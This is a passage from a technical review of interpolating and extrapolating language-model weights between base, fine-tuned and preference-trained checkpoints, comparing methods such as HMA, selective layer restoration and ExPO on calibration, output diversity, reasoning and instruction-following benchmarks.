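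Hu and colleagues call this curve Pareto-superior. For their accuracy and calibration results, they use the term when the mixtures do better than the straight line between the two parents' scores, which is a weaker claim than beating both parents on both measures. The curve also comes from a single model. It does not show that individual answers stayed as good as the instruct model's, because utility rewards variety.

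The curve omits the instruct model at higher temperatures, so it does not test the paper's claim that temperature scaling cannot improve open-ended writing.

### Predicting how groups of people answer

SimBench combines 20 datasets from the social and behavioural sciences, on subjects from moral dilemmas to economic choices. It tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group's answers to a question. Hu and colleagues report scores of 7.7 for the base model, 18.2 for the instruct model and 20.4 for the best mixture, where higher is better. They do not say which model or λ produced these scores.

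The base model scored by far the worst of the three. Moving a step from the instruct model toward the base model improved the score, but moving all the way lowered it by more than ten points. This suggests that interpolation does not simply restore an ability that post-training removed, since the base model should then have scored best.

To predict a group's answers, a model has to understand from the prompt which group and question it is dealing with, and spread its probability the way people spread their answers. Post-training may improve the first ability and weaken the second. Suppose the instruct model identifies the more popular of two answers but gives it 99%. The prediction is off by 9 points if 90% of the group chose that answer, and by 44 points if 55% did. An interpolated model that gives the answer 80% would be off by 10 and 25 points, so it would do much better on divisive questions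 and hardly worse on the others.

This explanation is untested. If it is right, a higher temperature might also improve the instruct model's score. The mixture's 2.2-point lead is the best result from several values of λ, so part of it may be due to chance. For someone simulating survey respondents, the large gap between the base and instruct models matters more than this lead. The base model was well calibrated on exam questions but did not simulate people well.

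### More attempts at a mathematics problem

Varied outputs are useful in mathematics when answers are easy to check, because a model can make many attempts and a checker can pick out a correct one. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that supervised fine-tuning improves results from a single attempt but makes further attempts less useful.

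Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B were fine-tuned for ten epochs on about 30,000 reworded problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, was calculated from the share of correct solutions among 100 samples per test problem. Pass@1 kept improving with more training, while Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked much earlier.

Dang and colleagues linked this to a loss of diversity. As they trained Gemma longer, its solutions to a GSM8K problem gave fewer distinct final answers, used fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps and became more similar in meaning. The model was converging on one solution per problem, whether or not that solution was right.

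They then interpolated between the checkpoint after the first pass through the data and a later checkpoint from the same training run. Their coefficient δ is the share of the earlier checkpoint, so λ = 1 − δ, and their δ range of 0.1 to 0.9 corresponds to λ from 0.9 down to 0.1. This path does not start from the base model, because the earlier checkpoint has already had one pass of fine-tuning.

Some mixtures had a higher Pass@1 than the later model and a higher Pass@k than the early one. Dang and colleagues chose λ = 0.5, which worked reasonably well on all their datasets. At this setting, both measures kept rising as the later model trained for longer, so extra training no longer lowered Pass@k.

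The gain also appeared in tests that required a single answer. Dang and colleagues chose among k attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, either by majority vote or with a separate model that scored the solutions. The Gemma mixture did 5 to 7% better than the last fine-tuned model, and its lead grew with k.

### Average errors and uneven errors

To explain these results, Dang and colleagues separate two features of a model's errors. Let m be its average error rate on a single attempt and v the variance of that error rate across problems. Then, for k of 2 or more,

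average Pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2)

At k = 2 the two sides are equal. In the earlier example, both models have m = 0.5. The model that solves each problem half the time has v = 0 and a Pass@2 of 75%, while the one that always solves one problem and never the other has v = 0.25 and a Pass@2 of 50%. For larger k the formula gives only an upper limit on Pass@k, so a change in m or v does not determine how Pass@k changes.

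Longer fine-tuning lowered m but raised v, because the model solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Sampling from the last Gemma model at a temperature of 1.5 lowered v but raised m, whereas interpolation lowered both. Dang and colleagues also tried temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6 throughout Gemma's training on GSM8K, and none gave a Pass@k as high as the final mixture's. This is better evidence than Hu and colleagues' that interpolation does something temperature cannot, although it comes from a very small model.

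Many of the models' attempts still repeated earlier answers. With the best ordinary sampling settings, one of the small models had a Pass@2 of about 57% on GSM8K. Submitting its two most probable distinct answers instead would have raised this to 76%.

Dang and colleagues also tested a larger model on a broader dataset, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 114,000 mathematics, science and coding questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, Pass@16 and Pass@32 improved more slowly late in training but did not fall. Interpolating between the models saved after three and five passes through the training data improved both Pass@1 and Pass@k. The test has only 30 problems, so the size of the gain is quite uncertain.

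### Reinforcement learning after interpolation

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model produces, so a model that makes the same wrong attempt every time has little to learn from. Dang and colleagues trained their small models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem, and rewarded only correct final answers. Starting from the mixture led to a higher Pass@1 with less data than starting from the last fine-tuned model. It also did better than starting from an earlier checkpoint, chosen because its Pass@4 was highest.

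They also proved that reinforcement learning will not restore the lost variety in a simplified case, where a model chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, whichever good strategy happens to receive more reward early on becomes more likely, earns more reward and eventually takes all the probability.

With a KL penalty, equally good strategies keep their original proportions. If a model uses one good strategy three times as often as another before training, it still does so afterward. The ideal formula for preference training implies the same result, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor. The starting model therefore limits how much variety survives, which gives a developer a reason to interpolate before reinforcement learning instead of after.

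The proof treats a whole solution as a single choice. With the KL penalty, Dang and colleagues proved the result only for REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO. They leave open whether interpolation has other drawbacks in larger models.

### Quality and diversity in generated music

Another approach is to tune one model for quality and one for variety, then interpolate between them. In *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation*, Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025) did this starting from a version of MusicLM, Google's text-to-music model, that earlier work had already tuned towards listeners' preferences.

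Their quality-tuned model learned to imitate *classifier-free guidance*, a technique that makes music follow the prompt more closely. Guidance runs the model once with the user's prompt and once with a negative prompt, here "Bad audio quality.", and combines the scores:

z = γ · z_prompt + (1 − γ) · z_negative

With γ = 3, classifier-free guidance triples the scores from the user's prompt and subtracts twice the scores from the negative prompt. This doubles the computation and makes the music less varied. Training the model to reproduce the guided scores removed the extra computation but not the loss of variety. The diversity-tuned model had the same training plus a reward for the embedding distance between two pieces written for the same prompt.

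Automatic measures of diversity changed roughly in proportion to the diversity-tuned model's share of the mixture, while quality stayed above a straight line between the two models' scores. The mixtures also had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than models trained with intermediate strengths of the diversity reward.

Cideron and colleagues then asked people to compare the equal mixture with four other models. Raters compared single pieces for quality on 100 prompts and pairs of pieces for diversity on 50 prompts. Three people rated each prompt. The table shows how often the mixture won, counting ties as half a win.

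| Mixture compared with | Wins on quality | Wins on diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72% | 28% |
| Starting model with guidance | 51% | 57% |
| Quality-tuned model | 52% | 58% |
| Diversity-tuned model | 61% | 32% |

The mixture matched the two high-quality models on quality and had a small lead on diversity. With 150 ratings, chance can move a win rate by about 4 points, so the lead is only suggestive. The starting model and the diversity-tuned model both seemed clearly more varied, so the mixture recovered only part of the variety that guidance had removed.

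The human raters judged the diversity-tuned model and the starting model equally diverse, although the tuned model scored higher on embedding distance. Cideron and colleagues noticed that models trained for diversity sometimes added too many background drums, probably because the embedding model was sensitive to them. Embedding distance did match people's sense of diversity better than token-level entropy did, but a model trained to increase it can raise its score without sounding more varied.

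Cideron and colleagues also interpolated between the quality-tuned model and the starting model, an approach that needs only one round of tuning. These mixtures had a better trade-off between quality and diversity than the starting model with guidance. Raising the temperature of the quality-tuned model did not significantly improve either quality or diversity. Both results agree with Dang and colleagues' findings on mathematics, although these music comparisons used only automatic measures.

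Training directly for diversity can also reduce how much diversity a model loses in post-training. *Spectrum Tuning* proposes post-training on tasks where the model must match a distribution of answers, and the CreativeInstruct method (2026) also promotes diversity during training. Interpolation is simpler for someone who already has both checkpoints, and selective layer restoration changes only some of the model's layers.

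## Mixing some layers more than others

A single λ keeps the same share of the fine-tuning change in every layer, whether that change made the model more helpful, damaged an older ability or did nothing. If the gains and losses come from different layers, using different coefficients for those layers could keep more of the gains.

Suppose that preference training raised a model's reward by 2.0 and cost it 6 points of reading comprehension, and that the effects of the layers simply add up:

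| Layers | Reward gained | Reading points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 3 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 2 |
| Late | 1.2 | 1 |

Undoing half of every change (λ = 0.5 in all layers) recovers 3 reading points and lowers reward by 1.0. Undoing the whole change in the early layers alone recovers the same 3 points and lowers reward by only 0.2. Real layers feed into each other, so their effects do not add up this neatly, but the example shows that a single coefficient can lose more reward than necessary.

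With a separate coefficient λ_k for each part k of the network, the formula becomes

θ^[k] = (1 − λ_k) · θ₀^[k] + λ_k · θ₁^[k]

Good coefficients are hard to find. In steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, there are 11 mixtures with a single λ, 1,331 with a coefficient for each of three parts of the model, and about 10²⁷ with one for each of 26 layers. Nobody can test them all, so each method needs a rule for choosing among them.

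### Averaging one part at a time

Lin and colleagues split the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). They interpolated one part at a time between its SFT and preference-trained weights, at a range of ratios, and left the other two parts at their preference-trained values.

The three parts gave clearly different trade-offs between reward and benchmark scores. Averaging the input part improved both. The same pattern appeared in models trained with DPO and PPO. These results fit Lin and colleagues' expectation that ordinary language tasks and preference rewards share low-level features.

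The gain in reward is the more surprising part of this result, because if preference training had reached its ideal solution, no step back towards the SFT model could have raised the reward. This suggests that training moved the early layers further than was best for its own objective. One possible reason is that each round of rejection sampling trains the model to imitate whole responses, including features unrelated to their reward, but Lin and colleagues did not test this.

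*LiNeS* (2024) reports a similar result for image classifiers. It starts from a fine-tuned CLIP model and shrinks the changes from fine-tuning most in the shallow layers. The share of the change that a layer keeps rises linearly with depth from a minimum γ, so γ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell only from 90.5% to 90.3%, while accuracy on other tasks rose from 38.0% to 48.0%. The procedure chooses γ for each model using a weighted balance of these two scores, which may account for some of the ten-point gain, but the gain is probably too large to come from that choice alone.

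Lin and colleagues next set the ratios for the three parts of OpenLLaMA separately, by hand. Read as shares of the tuned model from input to output, one set of patterns was λ = (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), (0.8, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.9, 0.9). They also tried sets starting from 0.7 and 0.6, with the same 0.1 increases. Some uneven mixtures had a better trade-off than any uniform one, and the same patterns tended to do well on different benchmarks.

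These patterns are further evidence that Lin and colleagues' α is the SFT model's share. On that reading, the uneven mixtures give the SFT model the most weight in the input layers, where averaging had already proved useful.

### Heterogeneous Model Averaging

Choosing layer mixing ratios by hand for every new model is impractical, so Lin and colleagues developed *Heterogeneous Model Averaging* (HMA), which learns them. HMA starts with a pair of already trained models and has four steps.

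1. Split the network into K parts, three by default, and give each its own ratio.
2. Fix the average of the ratios. With an average λ of 0.8, for example, (0.7, 0.8, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.6, 0.9) are both allowed.
3. Run the preference-trained model on prompts from its training data and keep high-reward responses. Lin and colleagues sampled about 2,000 from the 5,000 responses with the highest reward.
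4. Adjust the ratios, and nothing else, to make the mixture as likely as possible to write those responses.

In symbols, with D for the saved prompts and responses, the last step maximises

(1/|D|) · Σ log π_mix(y | x)

over the K ratios. The aim is a mixture with a high reward. Maximising reward directly would mean another round of reinforcement learning, with all its instability. Raising the probability of responses that already have high rewards is a cheap substitute, since it only needs ordinary supervised training of K numbers.

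The average must be fixed because the saved responses came from the preference-trained model, which already gives them about as much probability as any mixture could. Without the constraint, the ratios would drift towards λ = 1 everywhere and undo the averaging. With it, HMA can only change how a fixed amount of SFT weight is distributed across the network. The fixed average also allows a comparison with the uniform mixture at the same λ.

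The procedure never measures reading comprehension, translation or any other ability it is supposed to protect. Lin and colleagues count this as an advantage because nobody has test data for everything a model can do. They compared HMA with *AdaMerging*, an earlier method that learns a separate ratio for each layer from one task's data. When they gave AdaMerging labelled reading comprehension questions, it did poorly on commonsense questions. But AdaMerging had 26 ratios to fit and HMA had three, so the comparison doesn't show whether the data or the extra ratios caused the difference.

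HMA had a better trade-off than uniform averaging with rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. How much better is harder to judge at any single setting because of an apparent slip in the published formula for the ratios. Lin and colleagues let each part have an unrestricted number s_k and compute

α_k = α · (σ(s_k) + ε) / Σ (σ(s_j) + ε)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and ε keeps the ratios from drifting too far apart. These ratios add up to α, although the method requires them to average α. With three parts and α = 0.2, the average SFT share would be 0.067, making the mixture about 93% preference-trained model. A factor of K is probably missing. If the experiments followed the formula as printed, HMA and uniform mixtures with the same α were not equally far from the tuned model. Comparing the two whole trade-off curves would still be fair.

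### More parts can mean more overfitting

Lin and colleagues divided the network into K = 3, 6 and 9 parts and found that the trade-off got slightly worse as K rose, although a finer division ought to help if layers really differ. At the same average ratio, reward went up and reading comprehension went down. All three settings still gave a better trade-off than uniform averaging.

They attribute this to overfitting, which the design of HMA explains. The optimiser has to place a fixed amount of SFT weight, and reward falls least when that weight goes into layers that matter little for writing high-reward responses. With three parts, each part contains some layers that matter and some that don't, so some SFT weight inevitably ends up in layers that matter. With nine parts, the optimiser can put the SFT weight in narrow bands of layers where it hardly changes the responses. Averaging there preserves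 the reward but may not recover any lost abilities.

Lin and colleagues tried penalising ratios that differed from the average. They weighted the penalty to keep the middle part of the model from changing much, and searched ten values of ε for the best model. A simpler safeguard would be to test a few important abilities on a small held-out set.

### The Zephyr result

Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to Zephyr-7B and the SFT model it came from. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the released Zephyr won 8.10% of comparisons against GPT-4, and the HMA mixture with an average λ of about 0.8 won 9.32%. The reading comprehension score rose from 37.47 to 38.93.

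The mixture beat the fully tuned model on both counts, as the three-part experiment had suggested. The gains are small, and with AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, chance alone can move a win rate near 8% by about one point. The comparison with the released Zephyr also doesn't separate the gain due to uneven ratios from the gain a uniform mixture would have given. In separate tests on the same models, judged by a public preference model, uniform averaging already had a good trade-off, and HMA improved on it.

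### Restoring a block of layers

HMA mixes the weights of both models in every part. *Selective layer restoration* (SLR), a method from February 2026, instead uses the pre-trained weights (λ = 0) in one continuous block of layers and the post-trained weights (λ = 1) everywhere else. Like an interpolated model, the resulting hybrid needs no training and takes no more compute to run than either parent.

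SLR combines the base model with the instruct model, and its purpose is to recover diversity.

A model with 32 layers has 528 possible blocks. Evaluating the stories produced with each one would take an enormous amount of computation, so SLR's developers built a small substitute task, *Constrained Random Character*. It asks the model for a random character from a specified set. An answer outside the set is invalid, and a model that always gives the same character has no diversity. If the prompt allowed ten letters, for example, an ideal model would choose each 10% of the time. Validity and diversity can both be measured exactly, with little computation and without a judge.

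The task showed a clear trade-off between valid and varied answers across blocks. The search picked layers 12–17, 12–27 and 17–27 for the three models tested, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. These blocks contain 6, 16 and 11 layers, numbered from zero. Because the blocks differ so much, a user would have to repeat the search for each new model.

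The researchers then used the same blocks on tasks unrelated to random characters. For creative writing, they asked for jokes, poems and stories, measured diversity by embedding distance, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the quality. Their baseline was a uniform mixture of the two models, with its coefficient also tuned on the random-character task.

| Method | Change in diversity | Change in quality |
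|---|---|---|
| SLR | +42.5% | −2.1% |
| Uniform mixture | +27.3% | −6.0% |

Both rows show changes relative to the post-trained models, averaged over three models and three kinds of writing. Recomputing the averages from the published scores reproduces the SLR row but gives +24.0% and −7.1% for the uniform mixture, so SLR's lead may be somewhat larger than reported. The averages also depend heavily on Qwen's jokes, where the post-trained model had very low diversity, SLR doubled it, and the uniform mixture raised it even more. The median gain over the nine cases is about 34% for SLR and 13% for the uniform mixture. Some of Qwen's scores also look wrong, since its diversity is identical for poems and stories under all three methods.

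The effect was larger on questions with many correct answers. Asked eight times to name a national park in the United States, the post-trained Llama answered Yellowstone every time, while the hybrid named eight different parks. On average over the three models, SLR raised the entropy of the correct answers by 112.7% and the share of possible answers that appeared at least once by 169.5%. The share of correct responses fell by only 1.8%.

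SLR also did better on school mathematics problems, but the test favoured it. The researchers used only the GSM8K problems that the post-trained model got wrong when it always picked the most probable token. On those, the hybrid Llama solved 15.4% of problems per attempt, compared with 4.5% for the post-trained model, and 94.7% with 64 attempts, compared with 66.3%. Any model that makes different mistakes would look good on this selection, because it leaves out the problems that the model newly gets wrong. The results show that many attempts from the hybrid are more useful on hard problems, but not whether its accuracy on the whole benchmark went up or down.

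### What the soup coefficients weight

The uniform mixtures in these experiments used coefficients of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.90. The mixture formula appears to apply them to the pre-trained model's weights, which would make two of the three mixtures almost entirely base model. The scores do not fit that reading, because the Llama and Gemma mixtures lost at most about 6% of the post-trained model's quality on any kind of writing, and Gemma's mixture answered 99.3% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with 99.4% before mixing. Only Qwen's mixture changed a great deal, losing 20% of its quality on poems and 15% on stories.

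Two small changes and one large one are what we should expect if the coefficients, including Qwen's 0.50, are shares of the post-trained model. The coefficients are therefore almost certainly values of λ. Anyone repeating the experiment from the formula would build mixtures much closer to the base model than the ones in the results.

This also limits what we can conclude from the comparison with SLR. A coefficient that suits random characters may not suit poems, and λ = 0.5 was evidently too low for Qwen's poems. A uniform mixture with λ chosen on writing samples might have lost less quality. The experiment shows that, for writing, the random-character task is a better guide to blocks of layers than to a single coefficient.

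### Early-layer and late-layer controls

SLR might work no matter which layers it restores to their pre-trained weights. To test this, the researchers restored the same number of layers at the very beginning or end of each network and repeated the open-ended questions. In the table, precision is the percentage of responses that were correct, and entropy measures the variety of the correct ones.

| Model | Measure | Post-trained | Earliest layers | Latest layers | Chosen block |
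|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Precision | 98.6 | 97.0 | 90.1 | 96.8 |
| Llama | Entropy | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.77 | 2.32 |
| Qwen | Precision | 99.9 | 97.4 | 69.5 | 97.8 |
| Qwen | Entropy | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| Gemma | Precision | 99.4 | 99.2 | 95.1 | 97.8 |
| Gemma | Entropy | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 1.83 |

Restoring the earliest layers did almost nothing, while restoring the latest layers brought back variety but lowered accuracy, by up to 30 points for Qwen. The chosen block gave the most variety in all three models and stayed within about two points of the post-trained model's precision.

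The choice of block therefore matters, but it is less clear whether a user needs to change any weights at all. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 brought the entropy of the post-trained models to 1.95 for Llama, 0.94 for Qwen and 1.26 for Gemma, all with slightly higher precision than SLR had at the normal temperature. SLR's answers were much more varied, and its lead over the post-trained model persisted when both used the higher temperature. Prompting was a stronger alternative. *Verbalized sampling* asks the model to write several responses at once together with their probabilities. With four responses per request, it raised the post-trained Qwen's entropy to 1.78, compared with 1.58 for SLR at the same precision. Llama and Gemma did better with SLR than with the prompt alone, and all three models gave the most varied answers when SLR and the prompt were combined.

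### Early layers or middle layers

Lin and colleagues gained most from the first eight layers, while the early layers were the one place where SLR gained nothing. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | HMA and the three-part test | SLR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | Base model |
| What happens to a layer | Partial averaging | Complete restoration |
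| What should improve | Reward and benchmark scores | Diversity at equal quality |
| Best layers | 1–8 of 26 | A block from the middle, longer in some models |

The findings are compatible if early layers can move back towards their earlier weights with little loss, which the results from Lin and colleagues, *LiNeS* and the early-layer control all support. Moving them back recovered scores on reading and commonsense in OpenLLaMA and on other image tasks in CLIP, but it did not bring back varied answers, which seem to depend on later layers. Lin and colleagues did not report diversity, and the SLR experiments did not include translation or reading comprehension. A single mixture that averages early layers and restores a middle block might therefore recover both kinds of loss, but nobody has reported trying it.

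*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that the layers between 20% and 80% of a network's depth were stable under supervised fine-tuning, while the final layers were highly sensitive. That matches the damage from restoring late layers. The paper's method trains only the middle layers and beat standard LoRA by up to 10.2% on GSM8K, which suggests that much of the learning to follow instructions happens there. Yet SLR undoes post-training in part of that region and loses little quality. The surrounding tuned layers may make up for the restored block, or the useful changes may lie in the middle layers outside it.

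Other rules depend on what each layer does instead of where it sits. Djuhera (2025), for example, merges a fine-tuned layer with its safety-aligned counterpart only where the fine-tuned one deviates from safe behaviour. The SLR paper also proposes finer control, by interpolating within the chosen layers or restoring single attention heads. However, it tests only whole layers, in models of about 7 to 9 billion weights, and leaves open whether a block found with random characters would still be the right one in a much larger model.

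## How helpfulness falls and how the coefficient is chosen

Moving a model back towards its base version restores calibration and variety but undoes some of the intended effects of post-training. Hu and colleagues measured this loss with IFEval, in which a response passes only if it obeys every checkable instruction in its prompt. This is a narrow test of helpfulness, because a dull or useless answer can pass.

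### What each step back costs

The table shows IFEval accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro for three Gemma-3 models. Each row moves the interpolation coefficient another 0.1 away from the instruct model.

| λ | IFEval, 4B | ECE, 4B | IFEval, 12B | ECE, 12B | IFEval, 27B | ECE, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (instruct) | 70.4 | 0.642 | 77.1 | 0.533 | 80.6 | 0.478 |
| 0.9 | 60.8 | 0.527 | 76.2 | 0.430 | 77.6 | 0.341 |
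| 0.8 | 49.7 | 0.468 | 67.1 | 0.395 | 75.6 | 0.312 |
| 0.7 | 40.5 | 0.399 | 55.5 | 0.352 | 64.0 | 0.284 |
| 0.6 | 37.0 | 0.334 | 48.2 | 0.311 | 52.3 | 0.254 |
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 0.272 | 47.5 | 0.265 | 51.9 | 0.219 |
| 0.4 | 29.6 | 0.215 | 40.7 | 0.219 | 48.2 | 0.192 |
| 0.3 | 26.4 | 0.163 | 35.5 | 0.173 | 40.7 | 0.156 |
| 0.2 | 22.7 | 0.109 | 26.6 | 0.125 | 30.7 | 0.119 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 0.063 | 20.9 | 0.079 | 22.9 | 0.077 |
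| 0 (base) | 20.9 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 0.024 | 20.3 | 0.037 |

For the 12B model, the first step back toward the base model lowers IFEval by 0.9 points and ECE by 0.103. IFEval has 541 prompts, so chance alone moves a score by about 2 points, which is more than this drop. The next three steps lower IFEval by 27.9 points and ECE by 0.119. Each 0.01 reduction in ECE therefore comes with a loss of about 0.1 IFEval points in the first step and about 2.3 points across the next three. At λ = 0.5 the model has half the instruct model's ECE and has lost half of what post-training added to its IFEval score.

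The 12B mixture at λ = 0.9 is also more accurate on MMLU-Pro than the instruct model (41.4% against 39.8%). At the same λ, the 27B model gains 2 points on MMLU-Pro but loses 3 on IFEval, while the 4B model loses 9.6 points on IFEval and also scores lower on MMLU-Pro.

### Gradual in some models, sudden in others

After the first step, ECE falls fairly evenly, but IFEval falls unevenly. The 12B model's steepest drop, 11.7 points, comes between λ = 0.8 and 0.7. The 27B model loses 23.3 points between 0.8 and 0.6. Both then lose less than a point between 0.6 and 0.5 before the decline resumes.

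In the other model families, much of the drop comes in the first step back. Llama-3.1 8B falls from 73.0% to 39.2%, more than half the distance to the base model's 7.8%. Qwen2.5 7B falls from 71.4% to 56.8%. Qwen2.5 1.5B falls from 41.2% to 26.6%, losing about four fifths of its gain from post-training.

The weights may not be the only cause, since Hu and colleagues may have used a chat template only for the instruct models. Their Qwen results are stronger evidence of another cause. SLERP and linear averaging give nearly the same weights, and at λ = 0.6 the two Qwen2.5 7B mixtures score within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, but they score 53.4% and 32.7% on IFEval. That gap of more than 20 points probably comes from the testing, for example from how a response is made to stop. For Gemma, the two methods agree to within 3 points at every λ, so its curves are more trustworthy than the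 sharp drops in Llama and Qwen.

### Past the tuned model

If stepping back costs helpfulness, stepping forward might add some. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, reported that it does. Their method, ExPO, takes a preference-trained model θ₁ and the SFT model θ₀ it started from, and computes

θ = θ₁ + α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

ExPO uses the interpolation formula with λ = 1 + α. If preference training moved a weight from 2.0 to 2.4, ExPO with α = 0.5 moves it to 2.6. Zheng and colleagues argue that preference training often stops short of the best model, partly because of the KL penalty, so a further step in the same direction should help. Under the ideal formula for preference training, λ = 1.5 corresponds to cutting the penalty by a third.

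They tested twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights, a much wider range than most of the evidence on interpolation covers. For each model they tried values of λ from 1.1 to 1.5 and kept the one whose responses scored highest with a separate reward model. All twelve models improved on both AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose by 0.3 to 4.5 points. Several of these gains are within chance error, but it is unlikely that all twelve models improved by chance.

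InternLM2-20B's win rate rose 10.1 points before the correction for length and 2.4 points after it, so much of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

Zheng and colleagues also trained one SFT model with DPO on different amounts of preference data and extrapolated from each resulting model. The win rates below are length-controlled, and the SFT model scored 8.7%.

| Share of the preference data | Best λ | Win rate after DPO | Win rate after extrapolation |
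|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The less training a model had received, the further the best λ extrapolated beyond it. A model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated did at least as well as one trained on all the data. Extrapolation helped least for the model trained on 40% of the data, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that this model had learned to write longer responses instead of better ones. Extrapolating even slightly beyond it made the outputs much longer, which shows that extrapolation amplifies whatever a model learned in training, including mistakes.

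Hu and colleagues got the opposite result when they extrapolated from the base version of Gemma-3 12B past its instruct version. Every measure worsened as λ rose. At λ = 1.5, IFEval fell from 77.1% to 58.8%, and accuracy on the hardest MATH problems fell from 55.8% to 33.9%. At λ = 2, the model solved 0.6% of those problems, and its MMLU-Pro accuracy of 11.6% was close to chance.

### Why the two results differ

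The two groups' results most likely differ because they used different starting points. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated along the change made by preference training, whereas Hu and colleagues extrapolated along all of post-training, including the switch from continuing text to answering as an assistant. When Zheng and colleagues tried a path like Hu and colleagues' with Mistral-7B, from the base model through its instruct version, the reward also fell. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning does not naturally optimise for human preference, so going further in that direction does not make people like the responses more.

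The length of the step probably matters too. All of post-training should change the weights more than preference training alone does, so λ = 1.5 is probably a much longer step for Hu and colleagues than for Zheng and colleagues. At λ = 1.1, Hu and colleagues' model had lost 1.7 points on IFEval, which is within chance error.

The two studies also measured different things. ExPO aims for responses that a judge prefers, and Zheng and colleagues did not measure calibration. Their models' MMLU scores changed by at most 0.8 points, but GSM8K scores changed more. Llama-3 8B fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, while one version of Zephyr-7B rose from 11.4% to 27.3%. Liu and colleagues had raised Zephyr's GSM8K score by a similar amount with a stronger KL penalty, which moves the model in the opposite direction. Since moves in both directions improved the score, the original low score may reflect the form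 of Zephyr's answers more than its mathematical ability.

These results all fit a pattern in which helpfulness rises to a peak and then falls as λ increases. In this pattern, the peak lies above λ = 1 for lightly trained models and near or below 1 for heavily trained ones. Zephyr-7B may be near its peak, since ExPO at λ = 1.1 and Lin and colleagues' layer-wise mixture, with an average λ of about 0.8, each raised its AlpacaEval win rate by about a point.

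### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The same peak appears after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used Qwen3-8B, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. They trained it in the direct mode, then multiplied the weight change by different factors, extrapolating from the released model. They scored each version on 90 problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

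| Training steps | Accuracy at λ = 1 | Best accuracy | Best λ | Accuracy at the largest λ tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.4% | 68.3% | 7 | 40.0% (λ = 12) |
| 67 | 42.8% | 72.2% | 3 | 41.7% (λ = 5) |

As in ExPO, the update from the shorter training run peaked at a larger λ. But no extrapolated model beat the 74% that the original Qwen3-8B scored when it was allowed to reason at length. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training mostly brought back reasoning the model could already do, and that extrapolation brought back more of it. Extrapolation also lengthened responses, from an average of 7,700 tokens at λ = 1 to 19,200 at λ = 3 with the 67-step update. At λ = 5, only 34% of responses finished within the limit of about 32,000 tokens, which helps explain the fall in accuracy.

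Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, interpolated between an instruct model and a *thinking model*, a version trained to reason at length. Both endpoints are tuned models, so the results reveal little about what a base model contributes, but they show how abruptly behaviour can change. The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion weights, with λ as the thinking model's share. Accuracy and response length changed slowly up to λ = 0.6 and then rose quickly, so the researchers tested every 0.01 between 0.6 and 0.7, repeating each test 20 times. For the larger model, most of the gain on the 2024 AIME came between 0.60 and 0.63, while on the harder HMMT competition real improvement began only around 0.69.

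The distance between the weights of the instruct and thinking versions of the 4B model was 7.9% of the size of the instruct model's weights, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. The mixtures still worked, and some were more accurate than the thinking model while writing less. Creative-writing scores dipped at some values of λ. Lan and colleagues read the outputs and attributed the dips to inconsistent formatting, where a direct answer and a reasoning answer had run together, rather than to poorer writing.

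None of these studies tested tool use, where a model has to write requests to other software in an exact format. Tool use could be as sensitive to λ as IFEval.

### Why the best value depends on the property

In Hu and colleagues' SLERP results, the best λ for Gemma-3 12B runs from 0 to 1, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Best λ |
|---|---|
| ECE on MMLU-Pro | 0 |
| GPQA accuracy | 0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 0.4 |
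| BBH accuracy | 1 |
| MATH accuracy | 1 |
| IFEval accuracy | 1 |

One reason is that the prompts differ. Hu and colleagues put five worked examples before each MMLU-Pro question, so a model close to the base can follow their format. IFEval gives no examples, so the model must already have learned to carry out requests.

Answer length also matters, because small errors add up. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each token of making an error that spoils its answer. A 300-token answer then succeeds 74% of the time. If mixing raises that chance to 0.3%, the success rate falls to 41%. A multiple-choice answer needs only one good token, so its success rate would hardly change. This may be why the instruct model still does better on MATH, even though the prompts include four worked examples.

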